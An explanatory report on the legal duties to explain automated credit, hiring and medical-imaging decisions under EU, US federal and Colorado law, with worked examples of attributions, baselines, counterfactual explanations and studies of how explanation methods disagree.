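In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. But state law can still require an audit of outcomes. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, says that their civil rights laws still prohibit unjustified disparate impacts, including when people apply for loans. A lender that operates nationally would therefore be unwise to stop measuring approval rates by group.

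The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in credit decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Such records could work the same way as area in the example. An attribution would show how much a rent record lowered an applicant's score, but the lender would need data on many applicants to find out whether rent records also separate one group from another.

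Those data are often hard to obtain. Regulation B restricts which protected information lenders may collect, although it requires them to collect some for monitoring. In the EU, ethnic origin, religion and health count as sensitive data, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally gave providers of high-risk systems such a ground for detecting and correcting bias, under strict safeguards. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, widened that ground. The European Commission's draft had proposed extending it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The EU does not count sex or age as sensitive data, so an auditor can usually compare groups by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

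When people's groups aren't recorded, analysts sometimes guess them from surnames and addresses, which can make the gap in approval rates look smaller or larger than it is. If the guesses in the first city are right for 90% of each group and the mistakes are random, the measured approval rates are 74% and 26%, and the 48-point gap between them is smaller than the true one. If the analyst guesses from the area alone, everyone in A counts as group 1 and everyone in B as group 2, so the measured rates are 100% and 0%, which overstates the gap.

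## What the law asks an explanation to contain

A lender that has compared its approval rates by group must still give each refused applicant the reasons for their own refusal. In the United States this duty remains in force after the repeal of the effects test, and EU law imposes comparable duties for many kinds of automated decision.

Laws differ in who must receive an explanation and what it must contain, and none of those in the table mentions saliency maps. The last column concerns an explanation that would stay the same if the model changed, such as an edge detector's outline of an X-ray or a fixed list of common reasons for refusing credit.

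| Law | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Must it be true of the model used? | Can the recipient contest the decision? | Would an explanation that ignores the model breach the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The person the decision is about | Which personal data the system used, and how | Yes | Yes, in most cases | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | What it needs to interpret the output | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, if the provider offers it as a way to interpret the output |
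| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person the decision affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In effect, yes | Not under this article | Yes, if it stands in for the main elements |
| Regulation B (US credit) | The refused applicant | The principal reasons | Yes | Not under this rule | Yes, whenever the reasons are wrong |
| Colorado, statute and August draft rules | The person refused or offered worse terms | The decision, the system's role and the principal reasons | Yes | Yes, by correcting data and asking for human review | Yes |
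| US medical-device law | Mainly clinicians | Intended use, performance and limits | The maker's claims must be true | Does not apply | Only if the maker claims that it explains the model |

### EU data protection law and a €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

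The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the leading case on what that phrase means. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. CK had a good credit score and wanted to know what had happened. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least by failing to properly justify why it had not. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) explains that the City Council of Vienna then had to enforce the ruling, but it was unclear what the company had to disclose.

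The operator made the refusal, but the duty fell on Dun & Bradstreet because of a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it.

The Court answered the Austrian question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation has to let the person understand which of their data the system used and how.

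For saliency explanations, the important words are "actually applied". An explanation does not describe the procedure applied to CK if it would be the same for any model, or if it accurately describes the wrong model, such as a version the company installed after the decision. The Court did not discuss explanation methods, so no ruling establishes that SHAP or integrated gradients is good enough. But a company that provided attributions from a method insensitive to its model would have difficulty arguing that it had met this standard.

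An explanation that is true of the model must also be intelligible. The press release says that communicating an algorithm does not count as a concise and intelligible explanation, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* says the same of a complex mathematical formula. A full list of a network's parameters would describe the model perfectly, but CK would learn nothing from it. A short list of attributions is far easier to read, but people may then assume that it is also correct.

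The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Attributions do not always contain this information. Under the earlier credit score of 3 × (years in current job) − 2 × (missed payments), an applicant with one year in the job and four missed payments scores −5. Suppose the lender requires at least 1. With a baseline of one year and one missed payment, integrated gradients gives −6 to missed payments and 0 to time in the job. An applicant who saw only these numbers would conclude that time in the job made no difference, but with three years in the job the applicant would have scored 9 − 8 = 1 and passed. The lender can find the effect of such a change by running the model again with the new value.

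To contest a decision, the applicant also needs the values that the lender used. An attribution such as "Missed payments: −6" does not show that the lender's file records four missed payments when the applicant has missed only one. Article 15 separately entitles people to a copy of their data, which they can read alongside the explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet also defended itself on grounds of secrecy. The Court held that a company which believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The recipient of a saliency map usually cannot tell whether it depends on the model, but an authority with access to the parameters could have an expert check this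 with the model parameter randomization test.

The judgment confirms that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, which a person can use after a decision about them. This settles the main point of dispute between Goodman and Flaxman, who expected the regulation to create such a right, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who argued in 2017 that it contained no binding one. However, the Court's suggestion about changed data closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt later proposed with Russell.

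The GDPR's "right to explanation" under Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means. If a doctor weighs the bone-age estimate alongside other evidence, the family probably cannot demand an explanation of the model under this right. If the doctor nearly always adopts the estimate, the SCHUFA reasoning might apply, though that case concerned credit. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

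### The AI Act has two explanation duties

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be correct and complete and, where applicable, describe any features of the system that help to explain its output.

A supplier could meet this duty without saliency maps by clearly explaining what the score means, how accurate it is and when it fails. But suppose the maker of a bone-age model includes a heat map and writes in the instructions that bright areas show what the estimate is based on. If the map mostly traces edges, the instructions are wrong and could mislead the radiologists who rely on them. Such an error is more serious because Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be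 able to interpret its output correctly with the tools they have.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

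The main elements of a decision may include more than the model's score. If a loan officer refuses someone partly because of a low score and partly because a payslip looks altered, a complete explanation covers both reasons. An attribution for the score covers only the first.

A family could not normally use Article 86 to question a hospital's bone-age estimate, because medical devices come under a different part of the Act. The article might apply if an immigration authority used the same model to help decide whether an asylum seeker is a minor, because Annex III includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications.

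The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems embedded in products under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming a blanket extension.

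Article 13 is in Section 2 of that chapter, so its start date has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it kept the original date and has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not yet apply. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. A bank that wants to avoid testing this argument in court should be ready to answer requests for an explanation now, and it may owe the applicant one under the GDPR anyway.

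### Credit refusals in the United States

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires an American lender that refuses credit to either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This duty long predates lenders' use of neural networks, and it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

A lender's stated reasons for a refusal must be specific and must be the principal ones. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the official commentary on the regulation, which requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

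An explanation that ignores the model could still be right by luck. Suppose a model uses 20 features, four of which were the principal reasons for a refusal, and the lender lists four features at random. On average 0.8 of them will be correct, and the chance that all four are correct is one in 4,845. A lender that always listed the four most common reasons would do better, but its notices would still be false for everyone refused for less common ones. Regulation B applies to each notice, so a lender cannot defend an inaccurate notice by pointing to high average accuracy.

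The regulation's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB said that lenders using complex models could not tick the nearest item if it did not specifically and accurately give the principal reasons for the decision. If a model refused someone because of where they shop, for example, the lender could not give "insufficient income" as the reason.

In an earlier circular, 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025.

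Withdrawing the circular did not change the regulation. The circular stated how the Bureau read section 1002.9, which is still in force, so a lender that gives false reasons still breaches it. Lenders no longer have an official statement that they need to validate their explanation method, but they still have good reason to do so, since they cannot otherwise know whether their notices are accurate.

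The reasons must be accurate for the model that made the decision. If the lender only tells the applicant of the right to request reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to reply, by which time it may have retrained the model. In the two-input example used earlier, with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the March model $2a - b$ gives attributions of 6 for $a$ and −4 for $b$, so $b$ counted against the applicant. If the lender retrains the model as $-a + 3b$ and uses the new version to answer a request in May, the attributions are −3 and 12. The notice would then list $a$ as the reason, although $a$ helped the applicant in March. A lender should therefore either calculate the reasons at the time of the decision or keep every version of the model with the exact inputs it received.

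Regulation B requires less than the GDPR in some ways. Its commentary says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a complete reason. The lender can use the signs and sizes of the attributions to choose the reasons, but does not have to include them in the notice. Section 1002.9 also gives no right to human review. The CFPB's 2023 circular describes the notices as a way for people to correct lenders' mistakes and improve their credit, and both depend on the reasons being true.

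Bank supervisors want explanations to help a bank's own staff understand its models well enough to challenge them. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to check that a model is conceptually sound, monitor it and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. A saliency map could support such a check if the method has passed tests on the model in question, but applicants would not see it.

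Monitaur reports that the 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, and argues that this exposes banks to risk. Monitaur has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells software intended to fill the gap. The exclusion would not cover an ordinary credit-scoring model, and it does not affect Regulation B, so a bank that used a language model to refuse loans would still have to give applicants accurate reasons.

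### Colorado's new law

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on May 14, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending, insurance, housing, jobs, education, health care and essential public services, and most of it applies from January 1, 2027. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can get more information, correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

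The requirement for the notice to give principal reasons appears in the August draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), not in the statute. The draft would require organisations to describe these reasons specifically and accurately, and an organisation unable to explain them accurately would not comply. An explanation that does not depend on the model would clearly breach the draft rules.

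The draft requires fairly little detail. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, and so would "health condition information". If a single fact led to automatic refusal, the notice must name it, as Regulation B's commentary already requires of lenders. The draft goes further than Regulation B when a principal reason was a risk score or an inference about the person, because the notice must then disclose the score or inference and identify the personal data it was based on.

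The rule on risk scores creates a problem for attributions when one model's output is an input to another. A landlord's model might take income, rental history and a property-damage score bought from another company. SHAP might correctly attribute most of a high security deposit to a damage score of 82 out of 100. The landlord would then have to disclose the score and say which of the tenant's data produced it. To do that, the landlord would need an explanation of the other company's model. The draft says developers should provide instructions, as appropriate, for working out the primary factors behind an output.

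Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* concludes that, once the rules take effect, employers will not be able to use a tool for decisions in Colorado if its vendor cannot supply the principal reasons for an individual output.

The final rules may differ from the draft, which the Department of Law revised on October 6 before holding a hearing on October 26. The statute requires the department to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that giving people their scores could let someone reverse-engineer a model, and proposes disclosing only the categories of data behind a score. That would protect companies, but a tenant told only that the system used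 "credit history" would not know how it rated them or which record to dispute. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two allied organisations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

Even without the draft's principal reasons, the statute also requires that a person who reconsiders a decision have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", and not simply defer to the system. If the reviewer's only source for those factors is a saliency map that does not depend on the model, the review does not meet the statutory definition. But the organisation need only offer such a review where it is commercially reasonable. The right to correct data also does not extend to predictions or scores, so someone can use it to have a wrongly recorded missed payment removed, but not to replace the score itself.

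Another disagreement concerns which decisions count. The October draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the outcome was consistent with it. An organisation can rebut this, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects, with some reason, that the presumption confuses agreement with influence. If a tool and a reviewer each get a yes-or-no answer right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 82% of cases (0.81 + 0.01) even if the reviewer never looks at the tool's output. But only the organisation knows how its reviewers work, so it seems reasonable to make it produce the evidence.

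California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but apply to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, people can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output.

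In California, a saliency map might matter even to a business that believes it does not have to explain its decisions to anyone. If the business says its reviewers can interpret the output because they see a map beside each score, its claim of human involvement is much weaker when the map does not depend on the model.

### Medical images

Saliency maps are most common on images, and many models that analyse medical images count as medical devices in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them. Colorado's law largely exempts such devices. The Senate's May 6 text, published by the Colorado General Assembly, exempts devices under FDA oversight from the notice and review duties, and Holland & Knight lists these devices among those for which the signed law makes special provision.

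No general FDA rule requires a device to explain each of its outputs. In nonbinding principles published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, the FDA advises makers of machine-learning devices to tell users about the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices likewise focuses on information for users about the device as a whole, such as its inputs, its accuracy in different groups of patients and its known limitations.

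American device law makes explanation a condition in one place. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA oversight if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding a saliency map, however faithful, would not free a bone-age model from FDA oversight.

False or misleading labelling makes a device unlawful to sell, so a maker can still break the law by selling a device with a false description of a map that does not depend on the model. Suppose the bone-age software draws an outline that would be the same for any model. If the manual describes the picture as an outline of the bones, radiologists can check its accuracy on a sample of X-rays. If the manual says that the picture shows what the age estimate was based on, the claim is false even when every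 bone is outlined correctly. The maker can test the claim about the estimate before selling the device by replacing the model's parameters with random ones and checking whether the picture changes.

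## Turning attributions into reasons for a decision

A lender whose attribution method passes every test still has only a list of numbers, and a refused applicant needs reasons. Getting from one to the other involves choices that can change which reason comes first, even when the model is a formula that fits on one line:

$$\text{score} = 600 + 2 \times \text{income} - 40 \times \text{missed payments} - 1.5 \times \text{card utilisation}.$$

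Income is in thousands of dollars, and card utilisation is the percentage of the credit limit in use. The lender approves scores of 620 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000, has missed one payment and uses 60% of the limit scores 600 + 80 − 40 − 90 = 550, so the lender refuses the application.

Before calculating any attributions, the lender has to identify the version of the model, the inputs it received, the pass mark at the time and the stage at which the application failed. The stage matters because some lenders combine a score with a human review. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B's notice rules, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was high enough but a loan officer then refused the loan, an attribution for the score doesn't explain the refusal.

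### Two baselines and two main reasons

The lender then needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. The table uses two, the average of all applicants and the average of those who scored just above the pass mark. A factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value.

| | Applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Just above the pass mark | Contribution |
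|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | 40 | 70 | −60 | 45 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −20 | 0 | −40 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 60 | 40 | −30 | 35 | −37.5 |
| Score | 550 | 660 | −110 | 637.5 | −87.5 |

Income is the main reason for the low score when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but when the comparison is with those who just passed, the missed payment is the main reason and income matters least. Both columns are arithmetically correct, and each sums to the full difference in score.

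The commentary allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for people at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. For a formula like this one, the two comparisons give the same numbers as integrated gradients and SHAP with the same baselines. The lender could therefore lawfully name either income or the missed payment as the main reason.

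The second baseline fits the decision better, because the group just above the pass mark changes whenever the lender moves the pass mark. But that group can be small, which makes its averages unreliable. If card utilisation varies among its members with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 25 people has a standard error of 4 points. That is equivalent to 6 points of score, more than the 2.5 points by which the missed payment leads card utilisation. With 2,500 people, the error falls to 0.6 points of score.

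For a nonlinear model, a single average applicant is a poor baseline. Averaging can produce impossible values, such as half a missed payment, and the model's output for such an applicant may mean little. The lender can instead calculate the attributions against many real applicants from the chosen group and average the results.

### From contributions to sentences

Credit models often use several columns for one fact. Suppose the lender's data has separate columns for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and the missed payment's −40 splits into −15, −13 and −12. Card utilisation, at −37.5, would then rank first, although the applicant's circumstances are the same. Adding up the three columns restores the original order. These sums are meaningful for integrated gradients and SHAP because each method's attributions are parts of one total.

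Grouping can also hide a reason. If a "borrowing history" group contains one contribution of −35 and another of +30, its total is only −5, so the group is left out of the notice, along with the −35 factor. Under the commentary, the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason, so it should check the individual contributions in each group before discarding the group.

The signs also matter when the lender ranks the factors. Suppose another applicant earns $80,000, has missed two payments, uses 80% of the card limit and scores 560. Compared with the group just above the pass mark, the contributions are +70 for income, −80 for missed payments and −67.5 for card utilisation. Software that ranks by absolute value would put income second, so a notice listing two reasons would include income even though it raised the score.

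For the first applicant, a notice might give the reasons as "one missed payment on your credit file" and "card balances at 60% of your credit limit". Vaguer wording would be acceptable under the commentary, but including the values takes no extra work and lets the applicant notice a mistake in the file. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. A separate law on credit reports requires lenders to disclose key factors alongside a credit score, but under the commentary, that disclosure does not satisfy the duty to give reasons.

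### Changing the factor and running the model again

Before sending the notice, the lender can check each reason by replacing the applicant's value with a better one and rerunning the same version of the model.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 590 | Refuse |
| Card utilisation of 13% | 620.5 | Approve |
| Income of $75,000 | 620 | Approve |
| No missed payment and card utilisation of 40% | 620 | Approve |

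The missed payment passes the check, because removing it raises the score by the 40 points that the attribution gave it. It was a true reason for the refusal, but removing it would not have been enough for approval, so a notice that said "you would have been approved without the missed payment" would be false. Lowering card utilisation alone could reverse the decision, even though it did not rank first with either baseline.

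In a more complex model, the change in the score may differ from the attribution. If a model lowers the score for the first missed payment and ignores any others, going from two missed payments to one has no effect, but going from two to zero removes the whole penalty. The lender should therefore test both a small improvement and the baseline group's value. If neither change raises the score, someone needs to investigate before the reason goes into a notice.

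Besides the inputs and the model version, the lender should keep the pass mark, the averages of the baseline group, the rule for grouping columns, the raw attributions and the results of these reruns. If the software samples at random, the lender should also keep the random seed. Another person can then reproduce the notice a year later. Nobody could tell without the baseline whether "income" was listed in error or because the applicant was compared with all applicants.

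### How often methods disagree

The choice of method can change the main reason as much as the baseline does. For the first applicant, the gradient with respect to income, missed payments and card utilisation is (2, −40, −1.5), so the missed payment is the main reason. Gradient times input gives (80, −40, −90), which puts card utilisation first. Integrated gradients, measured against all applicants, puts income first.

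Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how common such conflicts are. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial firms, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most of the interviewees looked at the top five to ten features, so the researchers defined feature agreement as the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

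$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both.

They compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of data, including datasets of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each and 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For the defendants, the models predicted whether a commercial tool called COMPAS rated each person as high risk. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in partly reversed order. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data. Disagreement for neural networks was also similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features much like the formula above.

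Feature agreement looked better, but on the COMPAS data it cannot fall below 60%. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists share at least three. Two random lists would share 3.6 on average, an agreement of 71%.

Some of the conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. A lender can settle that conflict by choosing the pair that measures what it needs. The commentary's comparisons with a baseline are closer to gradient times input and integrated gradients.

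Practitioners often settle conflicts between explanations in other ways. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky because the explanation that contradicts it may be the one that reveals a fault. Only 14 people answered a question about their daily work, and 12 of them (86%) described using personal rules of thumb or having no way to resolve conflicts.

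*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make notices more consistent, but two methods can give the same wrong reason, so a lender would still have to rerun the model to check.

### FinRegLab's tests on credit models

The best evidence that attributions can supply usable reasons comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre whose funders for this project included JPMorgan Chase. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used real American credit records from 2009 to 2017 to build simple models and complex ones with hundreds of features. They selected 3,000 applicants for whom one of the complex models predicted a default risk above 10%. Five commercial tools and four open-source ones then identified four features that had driven each refusal.

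Nobody knew the correct four features, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one, they found another applicant who closely resembled the refused person on the four chosen features. If those features drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the other, they changed the four features in each refused applicant's favour and counted how many the model then approved. They repeated both tests with four random features for comparison.

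| | SHAP, ranked by push towards refusal | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: lookalikes approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: approved after the change (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: approved after the change | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than random choice, while LIME did only slightly better. Two tools that ranked SHAP values by absolute size, and so could name features that had helped the applicant, let through 15–24% of the lookalikes. LIME did much better on logistic regression and beat SHAP on the second test, which makes sense because LIME fits a linear model.

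The lookalike test alone would not be enough for a legal notice. People who match on four features also tend to match on anything correlated with them, so a tool could score well by naming features that the model never used. The second test partly guards against this, because Blattner and colleagues also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. For the complex models, every SHAP tool that ranked features by their push towards refusal had named features with a larger effect than the correlated ones.

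Good tools still identified different features. On complex models, pairs of these better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, compared with 2.4 on logistic regression. The study's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that much of this disagreement disappears once related features are grouped. Sorting the features into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the overlap only from 1.8 to 2.25. Sorting by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but that scheme has only four categories, and the average for all pairs of tools, including the weak ones, was even higher, at 3.5. A type of loan, such as credit cards, is also too vague to be a useful reason for a decision.

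The reasons also depended on the model. When the same SHAP tool explained decisions about the same applicants under the two complex models, only 30% of the named features matched. This is another argument for keeping the model version that made the decision.

The study has two important gaps for anyone writing notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so they did not test how to turn features into plain-language reasons. They also did not compare complex models accompanied by explanations with models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

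### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a different kind of explanation in 2017. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have led to approval:

$$x_c = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the model approves } x',$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change. The rows of the rerun table that end in approval are candidates. Explanations of this kind need only the ability to run the model, they use no unfamiliar quantities, and they take the pass mark into account automatically.

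Counterfactual explanations, like attributions, depend on a choice that the formula does not settle. To find the nearest approval, the lender has to decide how much income is equivalent to a missed payment. Suppose $15,000 of income, one missed payment and 25 points of card utilisation each count as one unit of change. The nearest approval then requires no missed payment and a 20-point reduction in card utilisation, to 40%, at a distance of 1 + 20/25 = 1.8 units. If one unit is instead $30,000 of income, the nearest approval requires a $35,000 increase in income, to $75,000, at a distance of 35/30 ≈ 1.2 units. With the same data, an applicant would be told about missed payments and card utilisation under the first scale, but only about income under the second.

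*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) questions whether people can act on either kind of explanation. A change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do. A loan applicant cannot undo a missed payment, for example, only wait for it to drop off the file. Actions also affect several features at once. Someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan lowers one balance and raises another. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant has followed the advice.

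FinRegLab's results support these doubts. It asked companies for changes that could get each refused applicant approved within a year. The suggestions worked for an average of 80% of applicants under logistic regression, but only 36% and 27% under the two complex models, even though they averaged 62 and 137 changes per person for those models. The most successful tool got 98% of applicants approved under one complex model, but it needed 235 changes for each. For the complex models, the suggested changes typically involved only one of the four features that the same tool had named as reasons for the refusal. A lender should therefore calculate the reasons for a refusal separately from the advice on how to get approved.

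A counterfactual alone may also fail to satisfy American law. "You would have been approved with card utilisation of 13%" is true for the example applicant, but it omits the missed payment. The notice has to include the missed payment if it was a principal reason for the denial.

### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Many applicants want to contest a decision rather than change their finances. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in data or computation. If the lender's file wrongly records card utilisation of 60%, an applicant who is told that 13% would have been enough still does not learn the recorded figure.

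Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a more general limit on a common argument for contesting decisions, that an explanation reveals an error when it conflicts with common sense. The error may not affect the decision being contested. Suppose LIME shows that, around this applicant, more missed payments *raise* the score. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. But the error may lie entirely in how it compares people with two and three missed payments, while its estimate for someone with one is correct, so the refusal could still be right.

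They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that finds a simple rule under which the decision hardly ever changes. In each case, even a correct intuition shows only that the model makes an error somewhere in the neighbourhood. Since most models make errors somewhere, this gives the lender little reason to reverse a particular decision. The theorems do not cover SHAP, although they argue in a note that one counterfactual version of it is even less reliable, because it depends on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

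Freiesleben and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would count for more.

- **Wrong data.** If the applicant proves that card utilisation was really 10%, the score becomes 625 and the lender should approve. Proving that the missed payment belonged to someone else would raise the score only to 590. To find out which errors matter, applicants need to see their data and try other values in the model.
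- **Information that the model never received.** In their example, a student accused of cheating produces earlier drafts of the essay. A borrower might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** A lender could repeat its training process 100 times with different random choices. If 70 of the models refuse the applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 are wrong, whatever the correct answer is.

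The last kind of evidence is weaker than the other two because it does not show which models are wrong. It gives the applicant a good argument for a human review, but the lender's model might be among those that are right. The paper argues that EU data protection law already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence. Attributions can still be useful for notices, whose purpose is to state the reasons for a refusal, because those reasons can be stated accurately even when the decision was bad.

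### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that explanations produced after the fact fail when the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. An engineer debugging a model wants the most accurate explanation, but a lender may prefer whichever one leads to the fewest complaints, and the applicant usually cannot check it. In the example, the lender can put income first without stating anything false by choosing all applicants as the baseline. Few applicants can dispute their own income, but they could dispute a missed payment recorded by mistake. Research cited by Krishna and colleagues also shows that model owners can make explanations mislead auditors.

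Rudin (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019) proposed avoiding this problem in high-stakes decisions by using interpretable models, which don't need a second method to explain them. Results from Krishna and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy. On the German loan data, logistic regression classified 74% of test applicants correctly, compared with 70% for the neural network. On the COMPAS data, both were 84% accurate. The loan test included only 200 people, so the four-point difference is eight applicants, and larger datasets may favour complex models.

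With an interpretable model, the applicant or a regulator could recalculate the score of 550 and confirm that every weight is correct. But they could not tell from the model alone which reason comes first, because even the simple formula in the example gives a different main reason for each baseline. A lender with an interpretable model therefore also needs a fixed rule for choosing reasons.

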